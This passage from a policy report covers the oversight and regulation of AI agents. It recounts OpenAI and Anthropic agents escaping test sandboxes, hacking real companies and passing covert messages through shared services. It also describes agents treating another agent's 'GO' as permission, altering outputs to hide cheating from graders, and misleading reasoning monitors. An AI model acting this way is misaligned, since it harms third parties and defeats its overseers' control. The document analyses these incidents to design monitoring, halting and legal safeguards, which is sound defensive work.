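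Much of this effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct flag, but they had read public material about the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Messages from other agents also changed what an agent was willing to do. One agent recognized that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data, but the rest continued.

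The decisive alert came on July 19, when OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual use of credentials inside its own network. By then, agents had also attacked OpenAI and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 20, investigators linked them to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

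### The 54 days before the alert

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents in the 54 days from May 26 to July 19.

| Date | Days since first access | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | About 0 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | 32 | A security tool detected agents scanning the network, and responders traced them to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
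| July 4–5 | 39–40 | The package service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | 51–52 | OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |

The entry for June 27 is the most troubling. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders had found the message board and knew which test it came from. A week later, the leaders of the outage response still didn't know the board existed. The company had information that would have justified stopping the agents, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

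The staff who rebuilt the service also seem to have treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. They fixed the fault, but the agents that had exploited it still had the same impossible tasks and looked for another one. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is still reviewing why it didn't.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so its monitors may do less well against a new kind.

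### Anything agents share can become a channel

Better sandboxes alone might not have prevented this. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the package service was the only way out that OpenAI allowed, and that the agents used it to post messages to each other.

The case supports the more general argument that two agents in separate sandboxes can leave each other messages without either sandbox failing, as long as both can read from and write to the same service. The service doesn't need a place meant for text. After OpenAI rebuilt the package service, the agents in this case spelled out messages in the way the service organized its files. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973.

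Any two agents that can write to a shared service could communicate through it. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a service shared by 500 agents opens a possible channel between 124,750 pairs. If the operator runs 50 separate copies of the service, each for ten agents, only 2,250 pairs can communicate this way, a reduction of 98%. Making the service read-only would close the channel, but some services are useless if agents can't write to them.

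In the glove market, the database of glove tests is an obvious place for sellers' agents to leave each other messages. They could use odd entries to signal prices, even though the market hides their rivals' quotes. The operator can't remove the database without losing the tests, but it can accept entries only in a fixed format and watch for ones that make no sense as test results. Watching the database also takes far less work than watching every pair of agents.

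Training can also be a shared resource. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the second message board ran on a model it had trained while the first board existed. Erasing the first board did not remove whatever the model had learned from using it.

Shared channels can also spread attacks. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next, although nobody had yet seen such an attack outside a test. He also reports that in September 2026, after tightening its controls, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. Almost every networked computer uses that system, and few people would expect it to carry a conversation.

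### Anthropic's cases and others

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional company's network. Claude was told in its instructions that this was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

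The three models involved behaved differently when they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and in all four it recognized that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that everything was simulated.
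- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.

Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An operator therefore can't rely on victims to report an escape.

Anthropic's own review had also missed an incident. While gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude examined these and found no other cases as serious as the four.

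In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior that was closer to what a market operator might see. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal, but it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

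Other organizations had similar trouble. The AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Green mentions that Google's Gemini attacked several websites, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

### Poor engineering, or models that outgrow it

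These incidents may show that the companies were careless, and Anthropic's cases are the strongest evidence for this. Its models got onto the internet through an open connection and broke into other companies by basic means such as guessing weak passwords. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It also searched recent tests run inside its own sandbox software and found that models had exploited several configuration mistakes, but none had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources.

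OpenAI was also careless. Many agents shared one credential, and nobody acted on the early warnings. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it left in place an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it gives its customers. In later experiments, it found that running a model with the instructions and software of its public products could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

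The other interpretation is that models have become too capable for ordinary engineering to contain. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents escaped by combining unknown flaws, and did so again within two days of a rebuild. Schneier's example of a model that could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine also supports this interpretation, because the tester had made no obvious mistake.

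An agent also has to be willing to leave, and more skilled agents aren't necessarily more willing. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they behaved badly far less often than earlier models had. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated beforehand that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

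Both companies initially favored something close to the first reading, then moved away from it. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the case mainly as a security issue, and later understood that its models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

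Ordinary care would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Ordinary care probably would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside, since nobody can patch an unknown flaw, but it could have stopped them, because the responders on June 27 knew enough to end the run. Operators of capable agents should assume that the boundary will eventually fail and make sure they can notice an escape and stop it before it does much damage.

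### What to record and watch

The operator should record every action an agent takes, everything that crosses a gateway, every message between agents, and every change to a shared service. It should also keep the agents' written reasoning where it can. Each entry should show which agent acted, for which owner, and which agent gave it the task. Anthropic's first review missed an incident because the company didn't know which runs had internet access, which suggests that each entry should also show what the agent could reach at the time.

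Agents should have no way to change these records. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read.

Some signals are obvious, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden address or a new administrator account that nobody asked for. Others look harmless on their own:

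- An agent has worked on a task for far longer than usual. In OpenAI's tests, agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned.
- A shared service is receiving more entries than its purpose explains.
- An agent cites permission from another agent that has no authority to give it.
- An agent is using a credential that the operator never issued to it.

The operator can also plant tripwires, such as a fake password that an agent has no legitimate reason to use. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems.

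An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its three main incidents. The monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A monitor that read the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. At least one monitor should therefore see the agent's actions without its reasoning.

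A company that trains its own models has to take care that they don't learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic changed the version of the monitor it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

Agents can also help with monitoring. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting holes, and having a second model check its actions before they ran. Such measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%, enough to lower an escape rate of one in three to about one in 75. In the glove market, a reporting tool would also give an agent something useful to do when it finds an opening, and the operator would learn where the opening is.

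### Who may halt what

When an alert comes in, the people on duty should have the authority to immediately halt any agent, close any gateway and shut down any shared service without asking a manager. They also need to know that nobody will blame them for a reasonable false alarm, or they will hesitate to act.

OpenAI's new rule addresses hesitation by requiring responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alert was correct, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run.

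Thirty minutes is reasonable for a break-in that takes 13 hours, but it is too long for payments. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, so an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. An agent that placed a $290 order every ten seconds, each under the glove market's $300 limit, would spend $104,400 in that time. Anthropic's monitor for its hacking tests blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. An operator should do the same wherever a delay would be expensive.

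### Tiered circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts agents when a measured quantity passes a set limit. American stock exchanges, for example, pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The tiers matter because a rule that could only close the whole market would trigger either far too often or far too late.

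The glove market could use four tiers, with limits invented here for illustration.

| Trigger | Automatic response | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries once to reach a forbidden address | Slow the agent and examine its next actions closely | Nobody needs to; it ends after an hour |
| An agent tries three times in an hour, or an owner's agents spend more than $600 in an hour | Halt the agents involved and cancel their credentials | The person on duty |
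| Agents with different owners leave unexplained messages in a shared service | Close the service and halt every agent that used it that day | The person on duty and the head of security |
| Two independent monitors report that an agent has reached an outside system | Close every gateway and halt the whole market | A senior manager with no responsibility for sales |

The spending limit would stop the agent with the $290 orders after its second one, at a cost of $580.

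A single alarm shouldn't close the market, because most alarms can be false when escapes are rare. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and two of these involve a real escape. A monitor that catches 90% of escapes and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest tasks will raise about 52 alarms a day. About 50 of these will be false, so each alarm has a 3.5% chance of being real.

Whether an alarm justifies a halt depends on the cost of halting. Suppose an escape would cost $100,000 if it continued, halting one agent for an hour costs $5, and halting the market costs $20,000. If halting prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real escape exceeds the cost of the halt divided by the loss, which is 0.005% for one agent and 20% for the market. A single alarm easily justifies halting the agent but not the market.

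If the operator adds a second monitor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both will raise the same false alarm only about once every four days. Both will also detect 81% of real escapes, so an alarm raised by both has about an 87% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify closing the market. But if both monitors read the same reasoning, an agent that misleads one will probably mislead the other, and the 87% figure no longer holds.

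OpenAI is developing something similar for its own research, with triggers based on severity and a set response for each level. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Only an agent's own actions should trigger an automatic halt, so that rivals can't cause one by making false complaints.

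### Stopping work already delegated

Halting one agent may achieve little if it has already given work to others. Suppose an agent delegates to five helpers, each of those delegates to five more, and each of those to another five, for a total of 155 helpers. If the operator tells the first agent to stop and each agent passes the order on, a 2% chance of failure at every step leaves about eight helpers still working on average. An agent that resists being stopped may not pass the order on at all.

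The operator should therefore halt every agent directly, using its own record of who delegated what to whom. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. Its experience in July suggests it needed them. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on July 19, but did not finish shutting down all known work on that family of models until July 23. On July 29, it found one more version still running.

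Short-lived credentials are a useful backup. If every credential in the glove market expires after 15 minutes unless the operator renews it, a helper the operator overlooked loses access within 15 minutes.

Agents can also leave behind programs, keys and accounts that outlast them. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents left programs that took instructions from elsewhere. Inside OpenAI, agents running on a different model found a key and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. In the first hours of July 20, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

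Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. If the glove market's operator stops an agent after it releases a payment but before it confirms the order, the dental practice has paid for gloves that nobody will send. The operator should block new actions, then complete or reverse each transaction in progress.

### When to resume

OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 after blocking the known flaw, but before it understood why its agents kept looking for one. The agents found another way out in about a day. Before resuming tests, an operator should be able to explain how the agents got out and what led them to try, and should have removed whatever they left behind.

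It should then test the boundary before letting the agents back in. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also confirm that every task has a solution, which would have removed much of the temptation in ExploitGym. They must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false, as one did in Anthropic's own tests.

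Work can resume in stages, starting with the least dangerous. Anthropic restarted its internal hacking tests once its new monitor and stronger sandboxes were in place, but kept some high-risk training environments closed until a person could review them. In late August, OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

Halting an agent should be easier than restarting it. A single person on duty can halt an agent, but a restart should need approval from someone who doesn't depend on the work getting done. Otherwise the people most eager to restart the agent will judge whether restarting is safe.

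### Australia's checklist for testing

In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* for organizations that test AI agents' cyber security capabilities. Its four key actions can serve as a checklist, and OpenAI's case illustrates each of them.

| Key action | OpenAI before the alert | What a live market would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access | Its controls dealt with unauthorized internet use, but agents also used the package service to communicate | A fresh analysis whenever it adds a tool or a new kind of seller |
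| Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke | Many agents shared one credential | A way to finish paid orders after a credential expires |
| Test emergency shutdown, and make sure staff can isolate systems or stop the test | Tools for stopping tests across the company were still in development afterwards | A shutdown drill that includes orders in progress |
| Fix vulnerabilities and learn from incidents | It blocked the known flaw and resumed two days after opening an incident | A way for customers and outside companies to report problems |

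The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is consistent with the Siren results, in which several measures helped, including telling a model the rules.

It covers only testing, however, and explicitly excludes the production environments where agents do real work. This difference matters most when an environment has to be shut down. A laboratory that stops a test loses some time and computing power, and Anthropic could halt all its hacking tests on the day it found a problem. If the glove market shuts down on a Thursday, a dental practice that needs gloves by Friday may have to turn patients away. Before the market's operator needs to use the highest tier, it should arrange another way to place urgent orders, such as a telephone line to the sellers. Otherwise, the staff on duty will be under pressure to keep the market open while they investigate.

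## Deciding who runs the environment and who regulates it

The pressure to keep a market open depends partly on who runs it. If the trade association behind the glove market is funded by a fee on each sale, it loses income every hour the market is closed. A government agency would lose no income, but it might take longer to notice a problem. The choice of operator therefore affects how strictly anyone will enforce the rules and how much an outside regulator has to check.

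### Four possible operators

The developer that trains a model has the most control over agents that run on it. It can retrain the model, monitor its reasoning and cut off its computing power. It has no such control over agents on another company's model, which is a serious limitation in a market open to all sellers. A developer also gains a good deal from lax rules, because customers pay for agents that finish their tasks, and agents with more freedom finish more of them. Outsiders can't easily check a developer, since most of the evidence is on its own computers. Anthropic found its fourth incident only while gathering records for METR.

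A commercial platform, such as an online store, controls accounts, listings and payments, so it can expel a seller in minutes. It earns money on each sale and may tolerate careless agents if others bear the losses. Unlike the other operators, it may also gain from overly strict rules if they keep out agents that compete with its own. Customers can compare it with other stores, and courts and competition authorities can investigate it in more depth, though slowly.

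A federation, such as the glove sellers' association, can enforce any agreement its members have signed, but if two of them account for half the sales, it will hesitate to expel either. Members have good reason to report a rival that cheats, but much less reason to report something that benefits them all, such as high prices. A federation of sellers therefore needs buyers or an outside auditor on its board.

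A public body can do things that no contract allows, such as fining a company that never agreed to its rules. It has no sales to protect, but lax enforcement still saves it money and spares it a fight with a large employer. It may also struggle to hire people who understand agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical staff. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most widely used models, offers $52,000 to $109,000. Britain's AI Security Institute offers $126,000 to $175,000, and METR offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000.

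| Operator | What it can enforce | What it gains from lax rules | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Almost anything, but only on its own models | More sales and faster research | Outside evaluators, if it lets them in |
| Commercial platform | Entry, listings and payments | More fees | Customers, courts and competition authorities |
| Federation | Whatever its members have signed | Profits that members share | Members, except where they all benefit |
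| Public body | The law, including fines on non-members | Lower costs and fewer disputes | Courts and legislatures |

It would probably be best for the association to run the glove market and a public body to inspect it, because a regulator that also ran the market would have to report its own failures. Few developers would hand an unreleased model to anyone else to run. They will usually run tests of these models themselves, so outside inspection matters most there.

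### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to refuse an agent

Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over how far a platform can control which agents access it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Browsers send each website a short label, the user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it.

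Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's agents in its store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the agent out while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the judge relied on an earlier case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, which had kept sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

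On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals canceled the injunction, which it had already put on hold. The court's opinion, by Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, and the court held that "whoever" means a person or an organization, which rules out the Assistant. The court also ruled out Perplexity on the evidence so far, because Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. This left the user, who has an Amazon account, as the one accessing Amazon's computers.

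The court was also worried about users, because the Act is mainly a criminal law. If Perplexity violated it by accessing Amazon, a customer who asked Perplexity to buy something there might be guilty of helping. Civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the Act, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

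Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The lawsuit continues, but without the injunction that would have kept Comet out. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal, because the court limited its decision to the facts before it and left open whether Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself.

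Under the ruling, American hacking law may not help the operator of an enclosed environment against an agent that logs in through a customer's own account. Suppose the glove market keeps an ordinary ordering page for people, and a dental practice lets an outside agent log in there. The operator would have to rely on its contract with the practice and on its own software. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but such terms normally bind only the customers who agreed to them, and a store would rather not punish its customers. The market would do better to use technical means to keep agents off the page, for instance by asking a person to confirm each order on a registered phone.

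Amazon has also used technical barriers. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That rule is reasonable for a restaurant with many competitors, but it is harder to accept from Amazon, a very large store that sells its own agents.

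### What the law requires

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires AI agents to work in enclosed environments. Some laws regulate the models that agents run on, and some require a few of the things an enclosed environment would provide.

The EU's AI Act covers most agents, but lawmakers wrote it before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it regulates components, meaning models and systems, but does too little about the settings in which agents work. Most of its duties for AI systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, a category that depends heavily on intended use, for instance in education or the courts. For models, the strictest duties depend mainly on capability, estimated from the computing power used in training. Neither test depends much on what an agent is permitted to do. An agent that can only answer questions about gloves may therefore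 face the same duties as one that can also spend $1 million on them.

The classification is also hard to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The company that supplies a system usually classifies it, since the Act generally doesn't require a regulator's approval before a system goes on sale.

The Act's rules on human oversight come closest to requiring part of an enclosed environment. A high-risk system must have a stop button or something similar. The supplier has to design these oversight measures or specify them for its customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the customers to put the specified measures in place. The companies that make agents' tools mostly fall outside the Act's main categories. The operator of a shared market might too, if it neither trains models nor supplies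 agents. The high-risk rules haven't taken effect. In June 2026 lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

A voluntary code of practice for model developers lists measures for safer "agent ecosystems", such as ways to identify agents and monitor incidents. Twenty-four developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the code doesn't require them to adopt any of these measures.

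The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which don't have to isolate anything. Article 57 originally gave each member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one in operation. Lawmakers have since changed several of the Act's deadlines, so a company that hopes to use a sandbox should ask its national authority when one will open.

The European Commission already has powers over general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents got out of tests and hacked other systems.

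The companies could reply that the Act doesn't cover such tests. It exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, but they ended up on another company's servers, so each side has an argument. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to use the Act against the kind of work that led to the most serious known escapes.

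In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. Their strictest duties depend on the kind of developer, which avoids some of the EU's problems with classification. But the laws focus on large developers, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that they may therefore miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

Bailey (2026) writes in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the Hugging Face incident would not have triggered a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Bailey gives no legal reasoning, but the claim is plausible for California. Developers there must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.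 Bailey wrote on July 27, before OpenAI had described in detail how its agents took over parts of its own network, so the claim is less certain now.

### What a duty to enclose would need

A legislature that wanted to require enclosure would first have to decide which agents to cover. Gardhouse and colleagues recommend looking at agents' tools, permissions and interfaces. One way to do this is to require enclosure when the worst loss an agent could cause without a person's approval exceeds a limit, perhaps $1 million, with a separate rule for any agent that can run code on other organizations' computers. An agent that can spend $300 on gloves could then stay on the open web. Like a deposit, the limit should cover all of an owner's agents together, including copies. The requirement also has to cover tests, because the known escapes began there.

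Lawmakers would then need to decide who may run an environment. To get a license, an operator might have to show that it can stop every agent inside, that its security staff don't report to its sales staff, and that it has the money or insurance to pay for the worst loss. It should also have a plan for handing over unfinished orders if it loses the license.

Inspectors would need to arrive unannounced, as the EU's market surveillance authorities already can, and they would need live access to the operator's records. There would also need to be many of them. If a regulator has 20 inspectors who each work 200 days a year, and an inspection takes four people ten days, it can carry out 100 inspections a year. At that rate, it would take ten years to inspect 1,000 environments once each.

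Even yearly visits may be too infrequent. In 2026, models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network only eight months after a model first beat its small one. Gardhouse and colleagues prefer continuous information about how agents behave to occasional reports. An operator could provide some of this information by sending the results of its automatic boundary tests straight to the regulator.

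The operator's duty to report should begin when an agent escapes, even if no one has been harmed. EU law requires reports of serious incidents where someone can establish a causal link to the AI system or model, but that link can be hard to establish with agents because the harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings. A better rule would give the operator 24 hours to report any unexplained access to an outside system, and more time to explain it.

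The operator should also have to warn the organization its agent has reached. Hugging Face treated its intruder as an unknown attacker, and many of the experts Bailey spoke to assumed a foreign government was responsible. A government that made the same mistake about an attack on its own network might retaliate against the wrong country.

Liability is difficult to assign because many companies contribute to what an agent does, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". Suppose an agent leaves the glove market and does $1 million of damage to a courier's computers. The fault might lie with the model's developer, the wholesaler that owns the agent, the maker of a tool or the market's operator, and the courier has none of their records. The simplest rule for the courier is that the operator pays first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. This would give the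 operator a strong reason to keep good logs, but it might also lead the operator to turn away small sellers that couldn't repay it, unless they could buy insurance.

American law has not settled much of this. Smith expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other kinds of lawsuit, such as a claim for damages.

Finally, the owner of an excluded agent needs a way to appeal. An operator must be able to exclude an agent immediately, but it should have to give its reasons, and someone independent should review them within days. The reviewer would have to settle disputes like the one over Muse. Constantin reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them, because they stay in secure storage. An expert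 could test these claims, and Meta could fix any problems the tests found.

Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, so people see products unrelated to their past purchases. This objection is about how Amazon prefers to sell. Perhaps a private store may exclude agents for that reason, but it would be a poor reason to exclude them from an environment that the law required agents to use.

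### Regulating developers or informing users instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

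Amodei's rules mostly concern how a company creates a model, while a duty to enclose concerns where agents work. The two overlap inside developers' own test environments. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue. An on-site outside evaluator might have questioned that decision. But Amodei's rules would not cover a small firm that runs a market carelessly or builds agents on a model anyone can download. A duty to enclose would not stop a developer from training a model that can escape any enclosure, so a government worried about both problems would need both sets of rules.

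*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* proposes showing users a sandbox's "health". This would require much less of everybody, since it needs no license and few inspectors, but it leaves the decision to users. Even the programmers who use Claude Code paid less attention to its requests over time. A dental practice is unlikely to know whether to worry that a sandbox is 40 days old. The display would be more useful if it showed an inspector's verdict, like the hygiene grades that restaurants in some cities must post. Even then, it would help only if the practice could switch to another market.

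### Capture, monopoly, surveillance and shared failure

Critics of licensing worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in December. Amodei runs one of the companies that would help shape such rules. The AI Act also provides some evidence for the concern. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Act's standards body draws most of its members from industry, and that critics accused several American developers of having privileged access as the code of practice neared completion.

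A license also costs large firms less per sale. If it costs $500,000 a year, a platform with 10 million orders pays five cents an order, while an association with 100,000 orders pays $5. A legislature can reduce this advantage by basing the requirements on the worst loss a market could cause, so that a small market in gloves has far less to comply with than a market in chemicals. It can also reserve seats for buyers and small sellers on the bodies that write the standards. Some regulatory capture is still likely, because most experts work in the industry and the public sector pays much less. But without any license, each operator would write its own rules, which would give the industry even more control.

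Perplexity's case against Amazon is mainly about monopoly. Perplexity says Amazon is suppressing a competing product because an agent doesn't respond to advertisements and upselling as people do. Chaffer takes the security concerns seriously and cites reports that Perplexity used "stealth" techniques to evade blocks on bots. But Chaffer also warns of the "bottleneck power" of whoever controls the systems that agents need. A duty to enclose agents would increase this power, since they could no longer go elsewhere.

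The usual remedies are to make operators apply the same entry rules to their own agents and let members take their records to a competitor. Another safeguard would be to delay the duty in any trade until at least two unrelated operators have licenses. These measures would make unfair exclusions easier to prove, though a dominant operator could still do harm.

Surveillance is harder to avoid, because an operator needs records to investigate an escape. The danger is that it will also use them for other purposes. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) claimed a right to monitor AI agents and restrict conduct that "degrades the customer shopping experience", which could cover nearly anything that reduces sales. The law could limit the use of an enclosed environment's records to safety and disputes, and require a separate body to hold them.

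It could also require the operator to delete them, but early deletion can destroy evidence. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, and a rule that erased everything after 90 days would have left nothing to investigate. A reasonable compromise is to keep for several years the record of which systems each agent contacted, and to delete the contents of its messages much sooner unless somebody has raised an alarm.

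Putting many agents in one place also means that one failure can affect all of them. Suppose every dental practice in the country buys gloves through one market, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that closes it for a week. During a closure, no practice could order gloves. With ten separate markets, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 10%, but the chance that all ten are closed at once is negligible if they fail independently. Their failures won't be independent if the markets all use the same isolation software or admit agents that run on the same model.

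It is safer to license several operators than one, and to require some technical differences between them. This also helps prevent a monopoly. But ten markets need ten times as many inspections as one, and with only 20 inspectors, inspection capacity soon becomes the limiting factor.

### Open protocols as the rival approach

The main alternative to enclosure is to build rules into open protocols, shared technical standards that any agent or website can adopt without joining a platform. Chaffer describes three layers. The first identifies an agent and the person or company behind it. The second sets out what the agent may do, why, and how its owner can withdraw permission. The third monitors and limits the agent while it works. Chaffer calls the resulting standards "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks.

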